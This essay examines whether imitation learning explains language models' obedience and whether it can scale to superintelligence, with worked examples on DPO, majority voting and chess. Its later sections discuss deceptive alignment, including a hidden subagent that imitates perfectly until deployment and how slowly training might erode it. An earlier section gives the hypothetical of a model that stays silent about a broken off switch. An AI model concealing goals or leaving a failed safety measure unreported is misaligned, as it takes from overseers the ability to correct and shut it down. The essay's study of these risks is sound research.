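# Iterated amplification, the limits of human imitation, and obedience in superintelligent language models

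## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers build such models mainly by training them to predict what people have written. This is a form of imitation learning, which means training a model to produce what a demonstrator (here usually a human writer) would produce in the same situation. Much of what AI assistants can do, from translating to programming, comes from this training.

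Some writers think imitation also explains why these assistants do as people ask. Human writing is full of requests and of people meeting them, so a model that learns to continue such writing learns how a helpful person responds. Training a model to predict text also doesn't reward it for getting its own way. On this view, a model's abilities and its good conduct both come from imitating humans. This raises a difficulty about superintelligence, meaning a system that thinks better than the best humans across nearly all intellectual work, because no human can demonstrate thinking of that quality. Such a system may need another kind of training, and the reason for expecting good conduct may not carry over. Candidates include reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and iterated amplification, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a person answers hard questions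 with the help of copies of a model and the model then learns from the answers.

### An exchange in 2024

The comments under an essay on the forum LessWrong include a short statement of the difficulty. The essay, *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (Yudkowsky, 2024), presents a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme. The scheme's spokesperson says that past investors got back 144% of their money after two years, and that expecting the same for the next investors is simple empiricism. An "Epistemologist" replies that the past and future payouts are separate propositions, and that only a theory can connect them. An honest fund and a fraud would both have paid the early investors. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, then applies the point to language models. He argues that present models behave well, perhaps because they cannot yet consider anything else, and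 that later ones might be clever enough to hide their goals and show their trainers what they want to see.

The point about theories is sound, and it applies to pessimists as much as optimists. The forecast that later models will turn against people also needs a theory to connect it with observations. The imitation account is one theory that links observations to forecasts. It offers a reason for present models' good behavior that would still hold for larger models built the same way.

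One commenter held roughly this view, writing that existing methods would not suffice for superintelligence and that scaling them up would not produce anything especially dangerous. The example was "GPT+DPO", a GPT-style text predictor with a modest round of training on human preferences. A forum member who writes as dxu replied that any system smart enough to transform the world is smart enough to be dangerous, because no natural class of world-changing tasks contains only harmless ones. It follows that a system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to transform the world, and companies will then have a motive to build something stronger.

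The first commenter objected that this, taken alone, is an argument against improving any intelligence, and asked why AI should be a special case. If someone tells a GPT+DPO model to kill a man and it does, that is terrible, but it resembles telling a person to kill a man, and societies have laws and policies for that. Such a model could be superintelligent and dangerous without threatening humanity's survival, because the danger would come from whoever gave the order.

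The comparison with a hired killer is weak in one respect. Societies can restrain people who carry out criminal orders because those people are no stronger than the rest of society. A superintelligent servant would give its master much more power than anyone else, and the history of autocracy is not encouraging about such cases. The comparison still separates harm that someone ordered from harm that nobody ordered, and most of the dispute about obedience concerns the second kind.

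dxu's reply contains the claim at issue. So far as models owe their safety to imitation, dxu expected them not to reach powerful and novel abilities unless some amplification step that does not imitate weaker humans entered the process. Either reinforcement learning would have to play a much larger part than it did in the models of early 2024, or a different paradigm would have to take over. With more reinforcement learning the argument for obedience gets weaker, and with a different paradigm there is no argument left. Safety of this kind, dxu thought, has a price, and developers pay it in capability.

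The two agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both expected GPT+DPO to stagnate and something else to replace it, and the first commenter agreed that the replacement could threaten human survival. One reason to expect stagnation is that a model of this type does not keep learning as it is used. Its developers could let it learn from whatever users type, but users could then deliberately poison its training data, whereas a more autonomous system could gather and check evidence for itself. The two still disagreed about whether a superintelligent imitator that only follows instructions is a real possibility, and dxu found it hard even to imagine one.

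They also meant different things by "transformative". The first commenter imagined AI systems hiring large numbers of people to learn new tasks and then imitating them, until almost the only job left for humans was advancing knowledge. That would change society as much as the agricultural revolution did, even if no machine thought better than the people it learned from. The claim is therefore easier to test if it is about superintelligence rather than economic transformation.

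### What the training methods do

Everything here depends on what "GPT+DPO" adds to imitation, and how much.

The first stage of training is **text prediction**. Developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The result is a base model, a language model with no training beyond prediction. A base model continues documents, and it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since human documents contain both.

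**Supervised fine-tuning** applies the same training calculation to a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of requests, each paired with a good answer. People usually write the answers, though developers also take them from other models. This is imitation learning in its simplest form, and it turns a program that continues documents into one that replies to requests.

**Learning from human preferences** trains a model on people's judgements of answers instead of on demonstrations. Annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. They usually add a KL penalty, a term that penalises moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference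 model, typically the fine-tuned model from which the run began. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so a model trained on their judgements can in principle surpass the people who wrote its demonstrations, although the KL penalty limits how far training moves it from the reference model.

**Direct preference optimization**, or DPO, is a shortcut to much the same end, which Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It needs no separate scoring model. Developers make two copies of the language model, freeze one as the reference, and train the other on records that each contain a prompt, a good response and a bad response. For each record they compute a margin:

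margin = log [ p(good) / p₀(good) ] − log [ p(bad) / p₀(bad) ]

Here p is the probability that the changing copy gives to a response, and p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. At the start the copies agree, so the margin is zero. If training doubles the probability of the good response and halves that of the bad one, the margin rises to log 4, or about 1.39. Training widens the margin, with diminishing returns as the margin grows.

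Even this light method can instil habits that nobody chose. The post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* relays reports from its author's students that DPO often makes a model unreasonably prone to long answers, even when the good and bad responses in the data do not differ statistically in length. The evidence is hearsay and the fault is minor, but it shows why "the annotators only rewarded good behaviour" does not fully explain what a model learned.

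**Reinforcement learning** is the general method of letting a system act, scoring what it did, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. RLHF is one form of it, in which the score represents human approval. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the end result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The model has no demonstrator to imitate, so it can find methods that no person ever wrote down. It can also find ways of scoring well that the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

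As dxu restated it, the reassuring view of GPT+DPO is that the base model gets most of its abilities from imitation, and that the small amount of further training selects behaviours already in its repertoire but is too little to build new strategic thinking from nothing. dxu regarded this as an empirical question and thought the models of the time gave little evidence about it. dxu later judged that subsequent reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, had largely invalidated safety arguments based on imitation.

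### Obedience and corrigibility

Obedience means following instructions, including any limits they contain. If an engineer tells a model to fix a fault without touching the customer database, and the model fixes the fault by rewriting the database, the model has disobeyed, even if the software now runs well.

Obedience also depends on whose instructions a model follows. A developer might try to make a model controllable by making it follow anything that looks like an instruction. Such a model would be dangerous driving a car, because text on a passing sign could steer it, and worse flying a military drone, because the enemy could order it to turn round. Obeying the right people therefore includes resisting strangers' orders, but training a model to do one can make it worse at the other.

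Corrigibility requires more. It means accepting and helping with correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible, including in cases that no instruction foresaw. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) describes a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. A rational agent would by default have reasons to resist, because an agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it after being switched off or given a different goal. Under the paper's criteria, a corrigible system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or shut it down, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve its programmers' power to correct it when it builds new systems or changes itself. Soares and colleagues examined several formal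 proposals for an agent with a shutdown button but could not show that any of them met all these requirements.

Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, used the word more loosely. He wanted a system that helps its users find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what the system is doing and remain in effective control of it. Soares and colleagues wanted to build corrigibility into an agent whose goals might be wrong, whereas Christiano expected it to emerge in any agent that tries to do what its user wants, since users nearly always want to stay in control.

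A model can be obedient without being corrigible. Consider a model that runs the machines in a data centre and carries out every order exactly. One night its sensor readings show that the operators' off switch no longer works. No standing order covers faults in the switch, and nobody asks about it. The model continues to carry out every order and does not mention the fault. It is perfectly obedient, but it neither repairs nor reports the fault, as Soares and colleagues demand, nor keeps its users informed, as Christiano wants. The operators will find out when they need the switch. An extra order to report such faults would fix this case but would not cover the next unforeseen problem.

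A model can also be corrigible without being obedient. It may openly decline a request and yet accept retraining that removes the refusal. An experiment that measures how well models follow instructions therefore does not measure their corrigibility. Imitating human writing may also produce more obedience than corrigibility, because that writing contains many examples of people doing what someone asked but few of people helping someone else change the helper's own motives.

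### Four senses of "superhuman"

The claim is that imitation cannot make a model far more capable than humans, and whether this is plausible depends on the kind of ability. "Superhuman" means better than the best humans at a stated task, but this definition leaves open in what respect the model is better.

Speed is the easiest kind of superhuman ability to get from imitation. A model that wrote exactly what a competent lawyer would write, but in ten seconds, would be superhuman in speed. Breadth is nearly as easy. No one person equals the best chemist, the best translator and the best tax adviser, so a model that matched each of them in their own field would have a wider range of expertise than any human, even if it surpassed no specialist. People who think imitation can't take a model past the limits of human ability usually accept that it can produce superhuman speed and breadth.

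Reliability means making fewer mistakes at work that people already know how to do. A tired accountant makes mistakes that the profession as a whole does not, and a model that learned from many accountants might reproduce what they agree on without their individual mistakes. Discovery means finding a proof, mechanism or method that no human had, and it is harder than reliability.

Discovery is the sense that matters most for superintelligence, but it is an imperfect test. A model might find something new by combining two literatures that no one person had read, or by doing a century of ordinary work in a month. Neither would require any single step of its thinking to be better than a good scientist's. A discovery proves that the system went beyond what people had done, but showing that it thinks better than people do would also require knowing how it made the discovery.

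### The argument in four premises

With these terms fixed, dxu's claim becomes an argument:

1. Language models inherit their obedience from imitation.
2. Imitation alone does not scale to superintelligence.
3. A superintelligent model must therefore owe its extra ability to a different step.
4. That step weakens or removes the ground for expecting obedience.

If all four premises hold, imitation gives little or no reason to expect a superintelligent model to obey. This does not imply that the model will disobey, because developers may have another way to produce obedience, such as rewarding it directly. The claim that such a method works would need a separate argument. The premises also do not cover corrigibility, which could fail earlier than obedience or for different reasons.

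The premise about inheritance would be weaker if obedience came mostly from later training, so that base models showed little of it, or if a system trained on almost no human text became just as obedient through reward. The way models misbehave is also evidence. One reader, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, summarised *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (Barnett and colleagues, 2025) as arguing that the bad behaviour people have drawn out of models looks mostly human, which fits human-like drives better than alien ones. The same reader replied that even an alien would use human language to threaten or persuade humans, and that some of the behaviour does look alien, such as responses to adversarial inputs (text built to make a model go wrong). Human-like misbehaviour is only partly reassuring, because a model that inherits helpfulness from its demonstrators can also inherit their deceit and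 flattery.

A model trained only on prediction would be strong evidence against the limit on imitation if it made discoveries that none of the people who wrote its training text could have made. Working faster or covering more subjects than they could would not count. Some people expect such models to be possible in principle. They argue that text carries traces of the world that produced it, so a good enough predictor must learn about that world as well as about the writers.

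Because imitation is limited, anyone who builds a superintelligent model will need a different step, but how different it must be is an open question. Amplification, in the broad sense, is any procedure that gets better answers from a system than a single run of the model, or a single person, could give. A developer can build such a procedure from imitation alone, by running a predictor many times and having it check and revise its own answers. If that were enough to reach superintelligence, the extra step might keep whatever safety imitation provides.

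dxu has argued that it is not enough. Scaffolding, the software that organises such repeated runs, works in this account roughly like drawing many answers and keeping the best, and the gain from each further draw shrinks quickly. dxu put the growth as logarithmic in the number of draws. If quality followed a bell curve it would be slower still: the best of 10 answers would lie on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and all of this assumes that someone can tell which answer is best. dxu conceded that letting a model reason step by step widens what it can compute, but called that a one-time trick. In research, on this view, the hard parts are forming a promising hypothesis and seeing what the results mean, and scaffolding cannot draw these out of a model that lacks them.

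The analogy is weaker than it looks because separate draws do not build on one another, whereas a chain of work can store a result and start from it the next day. And if developers train the model on its own amplified answers, the distribution it draws from will also change, which is the idea behind iterated amplification. If the benefits of scaffolding kept growing long after they should have flattened according to the best-of-many calculation, that would be evidence against dxu on this point.

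The remaining premise is that reinforcement learning erodes obedience. Models that had undergone heavy reinforcement learning and still obeyed as well as their lightly trained predecessors would count against it, especially if they obeyed when disobedience would have raised their score and nothing suggested that anyone was watching. Yudkowsky's warning is especially relevant here, because a sufficiently able model would behave well under observation whatever its goals, so passing a test becomes weaker evidence as ability rises. But the premise can still be tested on weaker models, which are poor at concealment. If reinforcement learning erodes obedience, some of the erosion should be visible in them and should grow with the amount of training.

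## How far imitation alone can go

The second premise of the argument is that imitation alone does not scale to superintelligence. The intuition that a copy should be no better than its original does not directly apply to a language model, which has no single original. It learns from the writing of millions of people, and nothing in its training limits it to the ability of the average one. Training only reduces the model's prediction loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, so the limits of imitation depend on what reduces that loss.

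### The prediction loss

The loss is the average of the logarithmic penalty over every position in the training text. Suppose that people who have written the text x continue it with token y in a fraction p(y|x) of cases, and that the model gives that token a probability q(y|x). The expected penalty after x is then

loss = − Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x)

with the sum running over every possible next token. It is smallest when q equals p, that is, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people write each continuation. Even then it is not zero, because people continue the same text in different ways, and no amount of training removes that part.

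Suppose 70% of writers continue "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra, which is right, and 30% with Sydney. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is closer to the truth, but its loss is 1.39. Training therefore favours the first model, which makes people's mistakes as often as people do.

A model can still lower its loss by inferring who is writing. Suppose half of those sentences come from textbooks, which are right 99% of the time, and half from online chat, which is right 41% of the time. A model that can tell the two apart from the preceding text, and adjusts its probabilities to match, lowers its loss from 0.61 to 0.37. It has learned something about which sources are reliable, but it still writes "Sydney" more often than not when the context looks like chat.

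### Predicting people and being one

Predicting a text well can take more ability than writing it did. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, then the first prime, then the second. Anyone who can multiply can write such a page. But a predictor has to factor the product to get the first prime right, and for large enough primes nobody knows a practical way to do that. A model that cannot factor has to spread its probability about evenly over the ten digits, which gives a log loss of about 2.3 nats for each digit of the prime. Similarly, a scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to report what the instruments showed, but a model predicting that section from the methods section has to anticipate how the experiment came out.

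Human errors are also easier to make than to predict, because predicting a particular slip requires knowing the person very well. Yudkowsky compares someone who can do this to an actress who plays the person and reproduces their mistakes without being as error-prone herself. Many texts also took hours or days to write, but the model has to predict each token in a fixed and fairly short series of calculations.

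Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task of these models is harder than being a human. Several commenters disputed this. One pointed out that being a human has no upper limit either, since a person can always get better at reaching goals. Another said that the comparison needs a standard of performance for each task. Predicting one's own sensory input well enough to live as a typical human is surely easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but this tells us little because it compares ordinary performance with nearly perfect performance.

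The two sides agreed on the more modest claim that the prediction loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability. This is enough to refute the idea that a copy can't exceed its original, but it does not show how far any actual model gets. In the example of the list of primes, the loss would reward factoring numbers of any size, but Yudkowsky took it as obvious that a GPT would not learn to factor large ones.

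Yudkowsky also concluded that the models themselves are predictors, and that it would be surprising if they thought as humans do. One commenter objected that the post established something only about the training task. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar objection by comparing AIs with humans. It argues that humans predict sense data on the same level that AIs predict tokens, and that this does not settle what either is doing on other levels.

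The more practical difficulty for a user is that a model's writing may not show the ability it needs for prediction. An actress playing a weak chess player may see exactly where he would blunder, and she will still make that blunder in the role. A perfect predictor asked for the next move in a weak player's game would do the same. To get better work from an imitator than its demonstrators produced, someone has to use its predictions in a way that leaves out the demonstrators' mistakes.

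### Averaging out errors

Counting votes is the oldest way to do this. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 60%, and their errors are independent. On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if the number of right answers is at least about two standard deviations below average, so it is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 instead took their answer from the same newspaper, they would be right or wrong together, and the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as each person alone.

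Real crowds fall in between. Suppose everyone holds the same false belief on a quarter of the questions, and on the rest each person is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each person is then right on 60% of all questions. The majority of a large crowd is right on almost 75%, because voting removes nearly all the independent errors. Adding more voters wouldn't help with the remaining quarter, because everyone makes the same mistake there.

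Lowering a setting called temperature lets a language model produce the effect of a vote in a single answer. The software usually raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, so a model that has learned a 60–40 split between two answers gives the first 60% of the time. At 0.1 it gives that answer about 98% of the time, and near zero it always gives the most probable answer. If the errors in its training text were scattered, that answer will often be the right one.

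Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if every demonstrator is equally likely to be the source of any given example, a perfect predictor sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best demonstrator. Its average score is the average of all the demonstrators' scores. The proof doesn't cover cases where some demonstrators write more often on the questions they are good at.

They then tried the idea on chess. They trained several small models, of 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each, on games from the free chess site Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 hold about a billion games. They trained one model only on games by players with skill ratings up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the written record of a game character by character. The models were given no board, no rules and, unlike the Go programs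 that improved by playing to win, no reward for winning. The researchers estimated each model's strength from 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three of its easier levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, as the theory predicted. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning only from 37.8% to just under 40% on average, and that the improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. This fits the usual picture of weak players, who play reasonably until they blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in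 a position is rarely the blunder.

The third model did not surpass its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were too uniform. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. As evidence, they found that the moves people chose in a given position varied less as the rating limit rose, though they could measure this only in positions that recurred often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

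Another possible explanation is that a model of this size can't play much better than 1500 from a list of moves, since none of the three models got clearly past that rating. 1500 is the rating of an ordinary online player. The experiment shows that an imitator can beat everyone it imitated, but not that it can beat the best humans.

The follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows the effect more cleanly in an artificial setting. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about a world of fictional entities and the facts connecting them. In one test, each expert had only a 20% chance of being right about any given fact and held a false belief otherwise. After training on the writing of 100 such experts, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, still answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. The model did well because the experts' false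 beliefs differed. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer. If the other 80 are spread over 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only one or two votes.

Two other papers support the claim that the gain depends on errors being different. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) measures how much the prediction loss falls when two expert models from a larger system are averaged. Pairs gained more when their errors were less alike, after the average loss of all the experts was subtracted at each token to avoid counting tokens that are hard for every expert. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced such differences by training each new weak model mainly on the tokens that earlier ones had got wrong. They then trained a stronger model on the weak models' combined answers, which improved it by up to 3.2%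 on familiar kinds of question and by a little over 2% on harder ones. Those gains are useful but far smaller than the jump in the artificial world, probably because language models trained on similar data share many of their mistakes.

### Choosing and combining experts

A vote goes wrong when most people share a misconception, even if a few experts know better. An imitator can still learn the right answer if the experts write more about the subject than everyone else does. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and for two demonstrators, a and b, they derive a condition that it must meet:

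average of [ (score of a − score of b) × (share of a − share of b) ] > 0

The average is over the test questions. "Score" means how well a demonstrator does on a question, and "share" means how much of the training text on that question comes from that demonstrator.

Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cooking 30% of the time, and a cook is the other way round. On a test with equal numbers of questions on both subjects, each gets 60%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, an imitator of both gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, even at temperature 1. If they write equal amounts about both fields, the imitator gets 60%, no better than either of them. If each writes only 20% of the text about their own field, it gets 42%. It is plausible that experts write most of the text in law reports and medical journals, but less plausible that they write most of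 the text on subjects about which everyone has an opinion.

Abreu and colleagues tested this by dividing their fictional world into 5,000 areas of knowledge. Each expert knew 1% of all the facts in one set of runs and 10% in another, mostly in certain areas. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy in both cases. It was more accurate when the experts kept more strictly to what they knew.

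In these tests, at least one demonstrator always knew the answer. Combining knowledge is harder, because the model has to answer questions that no single demonstrator could. One expert might know where a person was born and another what language people speak there, so neither can name the language of the person's birthplace. To test this, Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on the single facts plus 80,000 two-step facts, each with both halves known to one expert. They then asked two-step questions whose halves belonged to different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules based on which names occur together. Rewording the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns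 the problem back into selection, since the model then only needs to recall one expert's fact and then another's.

So an imitator can go beyond what each of its demonstrators knew, although here it did so unreliably. But a patient person with all the experts' notes could have answered every question without any idea that was missing from them. Some discoveries similarly combine ideas from two existing literatures. Others needed a concept that nobody had yet written down, and this experiment doesn't test whether an imitator could make those.

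### Asking for a superhuman author

Perhaps the model has abilities that none of its demonstrators had, and only needs the right prompt. If it has learned to predict the writing of all sorts of authors, someone could describe an author better than any who ever lived and ask for that author's work. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examined this idea at length. They treat a prompt as evidence. The model has a document in front of it, infers what kind of world and what kind of author could have produced it, and predicts the rest accordingly:

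p(text | prompt) = Σ p(author | prompt) × p(text | author, prompt)

A model that predicts text accurately won't necessarily produce the best possible text. Suppose the prompt is a heading that promises a full solution to a famous open problem. Judging by existing writing, almost all documents with such a heading come from capable people who overstate their results, cranks, or humorists. If the model puts the chance that the author really has the solution at one in 10,000, then about one sample in 10,000 will be its prediction of a real solution. The rest will be predictions of a good human's attempt, or worse.

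Lowering the temperature makes this worse because it removes rare continuations, and here the solution is one of them. Removing them helps when they are blunders.

Hubinger and colleagues tried a heading of this kind on a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Given only "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution and described its outline in general terms. The new prompt changed the kind of document the model predicted, but that document still only claimed to solve the problem. They point out that the model was fine-tuned rather than a pure predictor, so the example is suggestive at best.

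More evidence in the prompt could help, such as reviews by reliable experts, news coverage, signed endorsements, or a date in 2050, when people will presumably know more. But GPT-3.5 seemed to treat texts dated in the future as present-day fiction. It often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues think developers could overcome this, for instance by labelling all training text with its true date and source, or by training on texts in the order people wrote them.

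A deeper problem is that very strong evidence for a superhuman author is also evidence that the author is not human. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. A prompt for work beyond any human may therefore lead the model to predict the output of an AI, possibly one that wrote the text to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous even if the model imitates the AI imperfectly. They conclude that conditioning can safely elicit at most what some conceivable person or group could do, and that asking for more than the model can deliver increases the risk without making the model more capable.

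Even with that ceiling, a model that could predict the notes of a strong research team after a year of work would be very useful, and Hubinger and colleagues describe the best case as slightly superhuman on individual tasks. But the model has to do the work it predicts, so to write a paper reporting a discovery nobody has made, it must make the discovery itself. Prompting can only draw on abilities the model already gained in training.

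### Speed, breadth, reliability and discovery

Speed and breadth are the least in doubt of the four senses of "superhuman". Abreu and colleagues point to chatbots that are equally competent on cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. Speed does have one limit, because a model does only a fixed amount of calculation for each token. It can answer instantly only if that amount is enough or if it has in effect memorised the result.

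The evidence on reliability is mixed. Imitators have become more reliable than every one of their demonstrators in amateur chess and in an invented world of facts, but neither experiment compared them with the best humans. The failure of the third chess model also suggests that the method may work less well as the demonstrators improve. The best people in a field make fewer mistakes and are more likely to have the remaining ones in common.

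There is little evidence on discovery. Zhang and colleagues state that their result offers no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not devise, and Abreu and colleagues list "skill discovery" among what their framework leaves out. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) used very small versions of open-ended work, such as a task called Triangle Discovery, to compare ordinary next-token prediction with a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once. On some tasks, no method came close to producing sufficiently varied answers. The models were small, so these results are weak evidence about large ones.

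Large models are hard to use as evidence that imitation alone can lead to discoveries, because their developers rarely stop at training them to predict text. In 2024, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post remarked that the question of what a pure predictor of human text could do had become academic, now that companies add synthetic data and human feedback. If such a model makes a discovery, any part of its training could be responsible. Whether discovery requires more than imitation therefore remains in dispute. The experiments on imitation alone have shown models that beat each of their demonstrators individually, but not a model that found something its demonstrators could not have worked out by pooling their knowledge.

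## Why imitation is thought to make a model safe and obedient

An imitator that stays close to its demonstrators may be a poor route to superintelligence, but it might be easy to control. The argument for expecting obedience from it goes like this:

1. A language model gets its abilities by copying what people write.
2. A good copy does not deliberately do what none of the people it copies would do.
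3. Light fine-tuning picks out a character already present in the text, one that is helpful and follows instructions.
4. The model therefore does what its instructions ask, much as a helpful person would.

The claim about good copies rules out only things no human would do. People do many things that nobody would want from an assistant, so the argument relies on fine-tuning to rule those out.

### The argument against extinction

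The most detailed defence of the claim about good copies covers only the worst outcome, human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept everyone's death. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation, and its training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from a human. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe needs to defend every step in their account of how it would happen.

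When a draft of the paper circulated in 2024, one reader agreed with its conclusion but not its reasoning. The reader pointed out that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, which is not evidence of what people would do if they could. A defender of the paper answered that most people eventually lose interest in more wealth and would not take great risks to get it. The reader doubted this, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without others' consent, given the chance to get it and spend it. The reader thought imitators are safe mainly because imitation will not make them powerful enough to be dangerous.

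The critic is right about control, since history doesn't show whether people were unwilling to take it or unable to. The point about extinction is stronger, because it depends on what people want, and hardly anyone wants their own family dead. But that doesn't rule out tyranny. And if an imitator is safe because it is weak, it will stop being safe as soon as someone finds a way to make it strong.

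### A goal hidden inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper rebutting six arguments that imitators would be likely to cause human extinction. In most of these arguments, some part of an imitator pursues its own goals. Two arguments of this kind are especially relevant to language models.

The "attention director" argument has been traced to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. In this argument, very good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to attend to and think about, and those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the system that directs attention will try to take control in order to predict better.

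Cohen and Hutter respond by considering what this part, which they call a subagent, would believe about its own actions. It might believe that they affect only the computation that produces the next prediction, or that they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both views fit its past experience equally well, and both require detailed knowledge of Earth, because the subagent helps to predict people who live there. But the second view also requires an account of how its actions reach the outside world. The subagent has never observed them do so, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects before it delivers its result. By Occam's razor, the subagent should adopt the first view, which is simpler, and it then has no reason to look for a way out.

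Cohen and Hutter argue that a planner needs more than a description of the world to connect its options to the computer it runs on. It has to compare all the actions open to it, including those it will not take, and a description of the world contains only what actually happens. They are replying to the obvious objection that a subagent that understands Earth must also understand its own computer.

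This rebuttal is strong for a model that learns only from a fixed body of text. A belief in wider effects would never improve such a model's predictions, so even a little added complexity counts against it. The rebuttal assumes that training favours simple explanations, which tends to be true of neural networks but isn't guaranteed. It would also be much weaker if developers trained the model on the results of long tasks in the world, because the model's choices would then have visible outside effects and a subagent that took account of them would do better.

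The other argument is about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can act differently afterwards. Hubinger and other researchers described this possibility in 2019. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 examples all concerned reinforcement learning, so they constructed their own version for imitators. In it, the network contains a subagent with its own goal. The subagent understands that training will alter the network whenever its output departs from what a human would do, so it imitates perfectly until deployment and then pursues its goal. It is as accurate on the training data as an honest imitator, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

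This requires the subagent to believe that its world will continue after the next adjustment of the network's parameters, and that the adjusted network will still be itself. Cohen and Hutter argue that predicting human actions requires neither belief. They also argue that some part of the network must work out what a human would do, and that during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve that answer every time. The subagent's parameters would improve accuracy more if they did something else, such as spotting exceptions, so training should gradually remove the subagent whatever it does.

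They concede that this last argument is not conclusive. It depends on the network's architecture, and gets more complicated when the subagent and the imitation share parameters.

Although there is good reason to expect a hidden schemer to fade, it might fade slowly. Suppose this subagent controls what fraction of the imitation gets through, and that the fraction is 1/(1 + e^−z), where the subagent sets z. At z = 10, 99.995% of the imitation gets through. The slope of the curve, which determines how strongly training adjusts whatever sets z, is then about 5,500 times smaller than at z = 0, so training on prediction errors would barely change the subagent. Developers commonly also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step unless the prediction loss counteracts this, and that would help to remove the subagent.

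The doubt about beliefs has a different weakness. People think about their futures and plan to protect them, and a model that imitates people can produce characters who do the same. Its training text also contains many descriptions of how developers train AI systems. A character that believes it is an AI in training could therefore scheme without any hidden subagent, because the model predicts that such a character would.

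### Christiano's narrower version

In an online discussion of imitation and reinforcement learning, Christiano gave a simpler reason for thinking imitation safer. An imitator won't deliberately take actions its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a model trained on human feedback may find very creative ways to get reward, some of them harmful. He thought most people had a different reason in mind. They seemed to expect reward training to make deceptive alignment more likely, but he knew of no precise argument for that. Some cited a reward-trained model that answered "no" when asked whether it wanted to be shut down, which he did not consider reasonable evidence of deception.

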